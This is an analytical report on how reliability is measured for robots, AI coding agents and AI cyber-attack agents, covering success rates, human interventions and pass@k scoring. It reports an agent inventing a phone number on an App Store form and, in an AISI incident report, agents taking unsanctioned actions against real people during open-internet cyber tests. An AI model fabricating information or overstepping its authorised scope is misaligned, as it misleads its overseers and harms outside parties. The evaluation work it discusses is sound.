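Tests in unfamiliar places come closer to what a buyer wants to know. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to it. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. That is a large improvement, but the robots still left the task unfinished in 44% of trials.

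A company making a promotional video chooses the scene and which attempt to show. A robot that succeeds only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of producing at least one successful take in ten attempts. Speeding up the footage fivefold makes a four-minute job appear to take 48 seconds. Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) warns that a significant gap remains between such demonstrations and reliable, repeated work. Continuous footage at normal speed is better evidence, though a company can still choose which day to show.

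### Measuring output and human help

Three measures describe continuous work better than a success rate per episode:

- cycle time: the time from the start of one unit of work to the start of the next
- throughput: the number of successful units divided by the total time, including time spent on failures
- mean time between interventions: the running time divided by the number of times a person had to help

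Unlike throughput, average completion time often leaves out failed attempts. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on training robots, reports both and counts the time spent on failed episodes only in throughput. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, warns that timing only completed jobs can favour policies that finish the easier ones.

The time people spend helping robots can change which robot is better. Suppose robot A succeeds on 95% of items and takes 60 seconds per attempt, while robot B succeeds on 80% and takes 30 seconds. The table compares their output with and without a three-minute human reset after each failure.

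| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful items per hour, no resets needed | 57 | 96 |
| Successful items per hour, with resets | 50 | 44 |
| Robot's working time between interventions | 20 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Robots that one person can look after | 7 | 1 |

Robot B is much better if failures have no consequences, but worse if a person has to fix each one. The last row is optimistic because it doesn't account for two robots possibly needing help at once.

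Physical Intelligence used throughput to measure the effect of reinforcement learning on its robots. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a robot practises a task and learns from its successes, its failures and, for some tasks, corrections by a human operator. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the first round of practice raised the success rate above 90%. The second mainly made the robot faster, and throughput rose by 50% over the two rounds. For making espresso and folding a harder mix of laundry, practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

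These success rates also depend on the time limits, which were 200 seconds for a shirt or an espresso and 600 seconds for assembling a cardboard box. Most box assembly failures happened because the robot ran out of time, so a longer limit would have raised the success rate for that task.

The published scores do not include the human help that went into training. Each round of practice on boxes had 600 attempts without help and 360 in which an expert could take over. People also reset the scenes and judged the results. A customer with a different kind of box might need some of that work done again. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) suggests that the amount of such work is shrinking, because the company's newer general model performs as well on a wide range of skilled tasks as versions trained for individual tasks.

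The time between interventions depends on what counts as an intervention. *Habilis-β* (2026) tests robots in continuous runs that typically last an hour, and counts an intervention whenever an operator stops the robot or it exceeds the time limit for a cycle. Under this rule, a shorter limit makes the same robot appear to need more help. In Arkhangelskiy's data, raising the limit from 30 to 240 seconds lengthened the measured time between failures but lowered throughput, because each unrecoverable failure was counted as taking the full limit. A company could therefore improve either figure just by changing the limit.

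### From one item to a whole shift

Small failure rates add up quickly in continuous work, as the table shows. It assumes that items succeed or fail independently and, in the last column, that the robot handles 165 items per hour. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives that rate for robots that use a Physical Intelligence model to pack online orders for the company Ultra.

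| Success rate per item | Chance of 100 items without a failure | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 37% | 36 minutes |
| 99.9% | 90% | 6 hours |

An eight-hour shift at this rate means 1,320 items. The robot would need a success rate of about 99.992% per item to have a 90% chance of finishing the shift without a failure. Failures often come in bursts, for instance when a batch of slippery bags arrives, which makes the stretches between bursts longer than the table suggests.

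Ultra can operate with a much lower success rate because remote workers step in when a robot gets stuck. Physical Intelligence shows continuous footage of one of its robots packing orders for a full shift at "96.4% autonomy". If this is a share of time and the shift lasted eight hours, people were in control for about 17 minutes. That could be one long rescue, which barely interrupts a remote worker's day, or 200 corrections of five seconds each, which require someone to be available at every moment. An autonomy percentage should therefore come with the number of interventions.

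Long runs can also contain many failures, so the length of a run doesn't show how accurate the robot is. Amin and colleagues describe an espresso robot that worked for 13 hours straight. At 200 seconds per drink and a 90% success rate, a run of that length would include about 230 attempts and 23 failed drinks.

Three of Figure's humanoid robots sorted packages on a conveyor belt for 200 hours in a live-streamed demonstration. Heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reported no failures, counting only hardware failures. In Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, the roboticist Ayanna Howard praised the length of the run but noted that some packages had their barcodes facing the wrong way and that a robot had knocked one off the belt.

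### Eleven months at a car factory

Figure's work at a BMW factory in South Carolina was a longer test with better-defined goals. In each cycle, the robot placed three sheet-metal parts on a welding fixture. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three requirements: a cycle time of 84 seconds, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles, and no interventions during a shift.

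These goals are hard to meet together. A ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles of 84 seconds. At 99% accuracy, about four of those cycles would have a misplaced part, and only about 1.3% of shifts would have none. To avoid interventions, the robot would have to be far more accurate than 99% or correct most misplaced parts itself.

Figure reports more than 1,250 hours of running time, 90,000 parts and 30,000 cars, and BMW Group gives the same totals. These totals show that the robot did a lot of real work, but not how reliably it did it. Figure gives targets for accuracy and interventions but does not state what the robot achieved. At three parts per cycle, the totals imply an average of one cycle every 150 seconds, well above the required 84 seconds. The robot may have spent much of that time waiting for the production line, so the average does not show that it was too slow.

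Figure and BMW also gave different accounts of the project's scale. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that a "fleet" of its robots was already working for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a single robot had been practising outside production hours until sometime in March. That robot then moved to live production, where it was still the only one and did one limited task.

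The robot maker AGIBOT has proposed measuring a fleet by multiplying the number of active robots by the autonomous hours each one works and by its output relative to a person (O'Shei, 2026, *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*). Ten robots that each work eight autonomous hours at half a person's speed would count as 40 human hours of work. O'Shei expects disputes over the figure for relative output, because people adapt to unexpected packaging and bin positions, while a robot's efficiency may hold only for a narrowly defined task.

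### What 20 perfect trials prove

Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers on robot models and found that they typically reported results from 10 to 20 trials per condition, with no confidence intervals. If a robot succeeds in seven of ten trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

A perfect record proves less than it seems to. If the failure rate is f, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

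f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot that succeeds in all 20 of its trials might be able to work all day without help, or it might fail on about one item in seven. Showing that it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. To have a good chance of passing that test, a robot would need a true success rate well above 99.9%, and even at 99.99% it would fail about a quarter of the time.

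A test of 3,000 items is impractical in a laboratory where someone resets the scene after each trial, but it is practical in a warehouse. At 165 items per hour, one robot would finish in about 18 hours. Companies that use robots could therefore publish much stronger evidence of reliability than most research papers do, provided they record every failure and intervention.

Claims about driverless cars usually give a failure rate per mile. Completing one journey proves little, because even a dangerous car completes most journeys. If a car had a 99.9% chance of driving each mile without needing rescue, someone who travels 12,000 miles a year would need rescuing about once a month.

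The standard is far higher for fatal accidents. The United States has had roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in recent years. By the 3/n rule, a fleet of driverless cars would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. Minor crashes are much more common, so a company can measure their rate sooner, but a low rate of minor crashes does not guarantee a low rate of deaths.

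A self-driving car's failure rate per mile depends on the roads and weather it was tested in. Dry, familiar streets are easier to drive than snowy ones, so a fair comparison needs human drivers on the same roads in similar weather. If a safety driver sits behind the wheel, a low crash rate partly reflects that person's alertness, so the result has to include how many times they took over.

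## From benchmark tasks to work inside companies

A company that logs its staff's sessions with AI agents can count how often people step in, much like counting how often a safety driver takes the wheel. OpenAI did this with its own researchers and published the results on 18 November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Between March and October, the rate at which agents succeeded without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

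OpenAI's agents succeeded on real work about half as often as benchmarks would predict. If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra means a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, and its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did (a β of about 0.8), the model should complete 89% of three-hour benchmark tasks and 82% of six-hour ones.

### How OpenAI counts a success

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, describes an earlier version of the method OpenAI used for the November comparison. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

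Leaving out uncertain sessions can greatly distort the measured success rate. Suppose the classifier cannot judge 30% of sessions and labels 46% of the rest as successes. The true rate could then be anywhere from 32%, if all the uncertain sessions failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded.

The number of human interventions matters even more. In the six months before the September post, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. If that proportion still held in October, agents would have completed 35% of such tasks alone and more than 70% when tasks with interventions are included. An intervention may correct an agent that has gone wrong, but it may also supply a preference that the researcher forgot to mention, which a human assistant would also have needed.

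Success also depended on the kind of work. OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for running models and serving them to users. An average over both kinds of work can rise even if the agents don't improve. If these were the only two kinds, and monitoring grew from a fifth of all tasks to three-fifths, the average would rise from 36% to 57%. OpenAI reported a notable increase in agents' use for monitoring in its September post, and warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March.

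Tight budgets probably explain few of the failures. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computation a day in October at list prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Researchers may sometimes have had several agents try the same task, which would improve their chances of success without changing the success rate per session.

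In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with the 35%, because the definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate. But a manager who took "can carry out" to mean "will finish" would be wrong about two times in three, even on tasks of less than a day.

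### Where the factor of 33 comes from

Google published comparable data on its staff's use of AI in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's figures with benchmark horizons at 80% success. He calculated that the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

He also gives larger ratios of 133 and 177, based on a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The larger ratios compare the companies' internal results with the best models from any developer, while the smaller ones use comparable models. This difference accounts for about a factor of four in the larger ratios.

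All of Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolations from Epoch AI's index. The 26.7-hour horizon is a weak basis for any ratio because it is also well above 16 hours, the longest horizon at which METR trusts its January suite. The smaller ratios, 33 and 41, are better supported. Multiplying the internal horizons by them gives benchmark horizons of six to seven hours, close to the seven hours that a 40-hour horizon at 50% would imply with GPT-5's slope.

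The internal figure for OpenAI is also plausible. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the October success rates, with the two groups of tasks placed at three and six hours, gives a 50% horizon of 2.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 17 minutes. This is only a rough check, because a curve with two adjustable numbers will always fit two points.

The gap is real. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. But a 33-fold difference in the horizon corresponds to only about a twofold difference in the success rate on tasks of a few hours. Success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that a modest drop in the success rate greatly shortens the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time.

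### Tasks that no agent could finish alone

A few impossible tasks can move that point further than any weakness of the model. Some requests leave out a fact that only the researcher knows, or require access that the agent does not have. Let u be the share of delegated tasks that cannot succeed without help, and suppose success on the others follows METR's curve:

p(t) = (1 − u) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Solving for t gives the horizon at success rate p:

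t = h × ((1 − u)/p − 1)^(1/β)

The table uses h = 40 hours and β = 0.8.

| Share of impossible tasks | Success on three-hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 40 hours | 7 hours |
| 10% | 80% | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| 15% | 75% | 26 hours | 75 minutes |
| 19% | 72% | 22 hours | 10 minutes |
| 20% | 71% | 21 hours | none |

If 19% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon drops to 10 minutes, about what Naam's ratios imply for OpenAI and Google. If 20% are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% at any task length. Critics have raised impossible tasks as an objection to Naam's comparison, and the objection is strong at 80% success.

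Impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. If 19% of tasks were impossible, an agent should still complete 72% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI measured 46% for tasks of about that length. Almost half of all delegated tasks would have to be impossible for that alone to explain the 46%. Unclear instructions can explain some of the remaining difference, since clearer ones raised GPT-5's pass@1 on OSWorld by 10.5 points.

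Impossible tasks would also help to explain why, as Naam observes, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than benchmark trends predict. As models improve, a growing share of the tasks they still fail are ones that nobody could do from the instructions given. Drawing the same rough curve through the March figures gives horizons of 54 minutes at 50% success and 13 minutes at 80%. By October the 50% horizon had grown more than two and a half times, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon had grown by less than a third.

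### Whose hours, and whose choice of task

The two measurements may count hours of human work differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who knows the company's code. If they do, and a newcomer would need three times as long, a three-hour task at OpenAI is a nine-hour task on METR's scale. The success rate predicted from the benchmark then drops from 89% to 77%.

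METR also gives every model the same tasks, while researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change as models improve. A researcher who has seen agents fix simple bugs may later hand over a vague performance problem. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by human time corrects for part of this shift, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in how much judgement they need. The measured success rate understates the models' progress if people delegate harder work within each time group, and overstates it if they learn which jobs suit an agent. OpenAI's figures don't show which effect is stronger.

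Companies also define success differently. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's ratings. The 26% is a share of all work, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that someone chose to delegate. A company could reach 26% by delegating a third of its work to an agent that usually succeeds, or most of its work to one that often fails.

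Outsiders have little to check Anthropic's figure against. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Naam is right that a company cannot infer from a benchmark horizon how long a task it can delegate. His ratios are much weaker evidence that benchmarks exaggerate the models' underlying ability, because the ratios are also affected by missing instructions, differences in how long humans take, and what people choose to delegate.

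### Passing the tests and producing acceptable work

Much of the remaining gap may come from different standards of success. METR's time horizon tasks are scored automatically, while a researcher has to be able to use the result. METR compared these standards in its *Research Update* (2025), in which agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. *METR Research Update*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, cautions against taking the exact numbers seriously because the sample was so small.

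In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The reviewers said whether they would accept each patch or ask for changes, and gave the main reason: the patch did not do its job, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality.

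The maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the patches that passed the automatic tests, depending on the model, LeadDev reports. The share of patches they accepted was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, according to daily.dev's summary of the study.

METR also had the maintainers review human-written patches that were known to be good, without telling them which ones those were. According to LeadDev, they accepted only 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's passing patches, the model is therefore doing half as well as those human developers, not a third as well, as the uncorrected rate would suggest. After this correction, the agents' scores were about half of what the benchmark suggests.

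Weak tests explain only part of the difference. Earlier studies found that 8% to 20% of passing patches on this benchmark were wrong, so many of the patches that maintainers rejected probably worked but were badly written or caused problems elsewhere. A request for changes is also a mild criticism, because human developers expect one and revise their patch, often in a few minutes. The maintainers' verdicts measure how often an agent's first version is good enough. They are a weaker measure of how useful the agent is to someone willing to ask for one revision.

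The benchmark predicts 89% success on three-hour tasks. If OpenAI's researchers were as demanding as these maintainers, that rate would halve to about 44%, almost exactly what OpenAI measured. The close match is partly luck, because METR tested older models on different work, and OpenAI's classifier may apply a more lenient standard. But the calculation shows that a stricter definition of success could explain most of the gap, even if the agents produced the same work.

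Some of OpenAI's own researchers share the maintainers' complaint. In interviews for the November report, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

### One realistic task, tried once

Researchers outside the AI companies have no access to such logs, but they can give an agent a real job and watch it closely. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for doing this regularly. An open-world evaluation, as the paper defines it, uses one or a few long, realistic tasks, often on live services. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and the researchers read the agent's logs instead of relying on a score.

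Kapoor and colleagues think benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do. Developers can train on any task that is precise enough to score automatically, which can inflate scores. But an agent may fail a task because it meets a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep software out of websites), even though it could do everything else.

For their first test, the researchers asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the coding easy because they wanted to see whether the agent could handle certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

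People intervened five times. Four interventions were necessary because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was needed only because the agent had lost track of where to find login details it had been given. Kapoor and colleagues count the run as a success with one avoidable intervention, but a measure of unassisted success, like OpenAI's, would not count it as a success.

The logs also contain details that a success rate would leave out. When filling in Apple's form, the agent made up a phone number instead of asking for one. The researchers had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. While waiting for Apple, it changed how it checked the review status without anyone telling it to, and its running costs fell from $35 an hour to $3. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, which Apple's reviewers either missed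 or accepted.

One success is very weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because its true success rate could still be as low as 5%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests show what an agent can do, not what to expect from a typical attempt, and that the tests cannot be used to rank models. They recommend reporting pass@k or the success rate for a given budget where possible.

Cost is one reason few people repeat these tests. The app test cost about $1,000, and an experiment at Anthropic in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns C code into something a computer can run) cost about $20,000. But about $975 of the $1,000 went on checking whether Apple had replied. Building the app and preparing the submission cost only $25, so repeating that part 20 times would cost $500. These repeats could stop before submission, as the team's two rehearsals did, to avoid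 burdening Apple's reviewers. Researchers could then estimate how reliably the agent does most of the job, and use a single live run to see whether anything unexpected happens in the rest.

### What one try per task leaves open

OpenAI's data cover far more tasks than an open-world evaluation, but they share its main weakness, which is that the agent probably tried most tasks only once. Nobody has a reason to reassign work that an agent has already finished. The 46% is therefore an average over many different tasks. It is good evidence that in October, a single unaided try at a two- to four-hour task inside OpenAI was slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. It is much weaker evidence about other workplaces, where staff may have less knowledge of agents and the agents may be less familiar with the work.

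The average also does not show whether agents would fail at the same tasks again. If every task had a 46% chance of success, a second run from scratch would raise the share of tasks solved at least once to 71%. In that case, a researcher whose agent has failed should start it again. If the same tasks fail every time, the researcher should do the work themselves.

A company could find out by saving the files and instructions from a sample of sessions and running each task ten times. Judging the results would take the most effort, because someone who knows the work would have to read all ten. For tasks where researchers intervened, the company could also add what the researcher supplied later to the original instructions and compare the success rates. If success rose sharply, the missing information had been the problem. If it did not, the agent probably could not do the work, at least with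 that budget.

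## What cyber attack tests show about budgets and retries

To test how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks, the UK's AISI already runs each model about ten times against the same simulated company network and publishes how many runs complete the whole attack. In May 2026, the best model completed the attack on a small, undefended network in 6 of 10 runs. In results published on 1 December, two newer models completed the attack on a harder network in every run except those cut short by a technical fault.

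### Progress, completion and completion rate

These simulated networks are called cyber ranges. AISI has experts build each one as a chain of computers, services and weaknesses, so that each step of an attack leads to the next. The agent works through the chain without human help. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take an expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network and nobody tries to stop it.

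Results on a cyber range can support three different claims. Partial progress is the average number of steps an agent completes. Full completion means that at least one run reached the last step. The completion rate is the share of runs that reached the last step.

Suppose an agent attempts a 32-step task, has a 96.3% chance of completing each step, and stops at its first failure. It finishes the task in 30% of runs and completes about 18 steps on average. If its chance per step rises to 98.4%, it finishes 60% of runs and averages about 25 steps. The completion rate doubles, while the average number of steps rises by about a third.

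As with robots, average progress can also hide how often an agent finishes. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete The Last Ones. An average of 30 steps would fit that description, but the completion rate could be anywhere from zero, if every run stops at step 30, to about 94%, if most runs finish and the rest fail immediately. Partial progress is still useful when no model can finish a range, because no other measure can show improvement then. It can also matter to a victim, since a real intruder may do damage long before the last step.

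### How much a larger budget buys

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With the same type of harness, newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, which suggests that the models themselves had become better at using a large budget.

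AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt.

The same example shows when retries use fewer tokens than longer runs. At 2 million tokens per run and a 5% success rate, a success takes 40 million tokens on average. At 50 million and 30%, it takes up to 167 million. Many short runs therefore look better, as long as a short run has some chance of solving each task. They may be useless on the 8% of tasks that no agent solved with 10 million tokens. AISI expects the number of tokens per success on hard tasks to fall at first as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens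 only prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and concluded that performance would probably keep improving with more, especially for recent models. According to The Decoder, a range test of this length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs help only if the cheaper model has some chance of finishing.

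### From three runs in ten to every run

In April 2026, AISI announced the first full completion of The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the last step in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In May, AISI published results for a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. The table also includes the results from December on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far. The last column gives the range of true completion rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

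| Range | Model | Runs completed | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
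| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The rise from 3 to 6 completions on The Last Ones is, on its own, weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better by luck almost one time in five. The claim is more credible because the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

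AISI's Zero Energy range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones and, unlike them, no weak route planted for the agent to find. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. Counting that run as a failure would put the model's completion rate at 92%.

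AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the table does not show a single trend. The completion rate rose even though the target became harder, so an easier test cannot explain the rise. Larger budgets might explain part of it, since a typical success on Zero Energy cost two to five times as much as a full Opus run on The Last Ones. The contrast between Sol and Astra on the same range is better evidence of a real jump in ability, though it does not prove that Sol could never succeed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI acknowledges more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped Sol.

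Retries matter less when a model succeeds more reliably. At a 30% completion rate, someone who wants a 95% chance of at least one success has to plan for nine runs. At 60%, they need four, and at the rates plausible for GPT-6.2 Astra, they need between one and three.

### How a time limit would have changed the result

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra's median success took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

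GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours, so at least 6 runs took that long or longer. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, the model's completion rate would have been at most 45% instead of 100%. A cap of $400 per run would have had the same effect.

The five hours in the headline is from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The work usually takes three times as long, so someone planning around that run would allow too little time. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but Thesis9 points out that building a test and passing it are different jobs. AISI has not published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy that would allow a fair comparison.

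### Reliable on one network

The 12 runs against Zero Energy all repeat a single task, so they show that GPT-6.2 Astra can repeat its success there, but not how many other networks it could break into. In the ThinkingBox experiment, agents passed some office tasks in all 20 runs and failed others every time. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra may be able to break into some networks consistently and others not at all.

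Irregular's FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware without planted weaknesses. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better on these tests than GPT-5.6 Sol at every difficulty level except the highest, where neither solved anything, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. These results suggest that a model that always succeeds against one hardened target can still fail against most others.

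The Zero Energy test was also unrealistic in some ways. The range had automatic security controls but no security team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the agent had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

A security team would probably make the biggest difference, because success would then depend partly on speed. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of discovering and stopping an intruder in each hour. A 15.4-hour attack would go unnoticed about 45% of the time, and a 42.6-hour attack only 11% of the time. If two models took these times and both scored 100% without defenders, the faster one would succeed about four times as often with defenders present.

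Earlier results show why success without defenders is a poor guide to success against them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in tests by Irregular, GPT-5.4 succeeded 88% of the time on challenges for attacking networks and 48% of the time on separate challenges for evading detection.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but AISI judged that they effectively started as attackers with an existing foothold. The success is still just as repeatable, but it provides little evidence about whether the models can break in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite having the same extra access. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

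AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The results therefore show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had tightened GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards after the version AISI tested. How often someone could get around those safeguards would have to be measured separately.

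Permissive tests carry risks too, and repeated runs can reveal them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026, across several models, with open internet access. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. If every run had the same chance of this, a test of ten runs would have missed it about 43% of the time. AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy test.

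### How OpenAI turns 16 runs into a score

AISI publishes the number of successful runs, but AI companies often condense them into a single score. In its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4, the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI used three scoring rules for three cyber tests:

- On capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden code to find, it ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12.
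- On CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real weaknesses in web applications, it reported pass@1 over three runs.
- On its own cyber range, it marked a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 runs succeeded.

The table shows what the same results would score under each rule, using the standard estimator for pass@12.

| Successful runs out of 16 | Pass@1 | Pass@12 | OpenAI's range rule |
|---|---|---|---|
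| 0 | 0% | 0% | Fail |
| 1 | 6% | 75% | Pass |
| 2 | 13% | 95% | Pass |
| 4 | 25% | 99.9% | Pass |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | Pass |

The capture-the-flag rule may be even more generous than this. OpenAI writes that it records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If that means it picks the best 12 of the 16 runs instead of averaging over every possible set of 12, a single success gives the challenge full credit.

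OpenAI chose pass@1 for CVE-Bench because it wanted to measure consistency, which helps an attacker work at scale and avoid detection. Pass@1 measures consistency better than pass@12 does, but pass^3 would measure it more directly, and OpenAI could calculate pass^3 from the same three runs.

On the range, GPT-5.4 passed 11 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. A difference of one scenario means little under this rule, because a model that succeeds in 5% of its runs at a scenario has a 56% chance of passing it. An older model, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed one scenario that both of its stronger successors failed. This could easily happen if all three rarely succeed at that scenario.

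In Irregular's test of GPT-5.4 on CyScenarioBench, a set of 11 long attack scenarios, the model solved five at least once, but its average success rate was only 11%. Even on the five it could solve, it succeeded in only about a quarter of its runs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven scenarios at least once. That is two more than GPT-5.4, but the count doesn't show whether Sol solved them more reliably.

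### Generous scores for risk, equal conditions for comparison

OpenAI uses its cyber tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a generous rule is useful there because it makes failure more informative. If a model fails all 16 runs of a scenario, its true success rate is probably below 17%, whereas a single failed run would rule out very little. GPT-5.4 passed the thresholds on all three tests, and OpenAI treated it as having "High" cyber capability because it could not rule that capability out. Wrongly rating a model "High" leads to unnecessary restrictions, but wrongly giving it a low rating could release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

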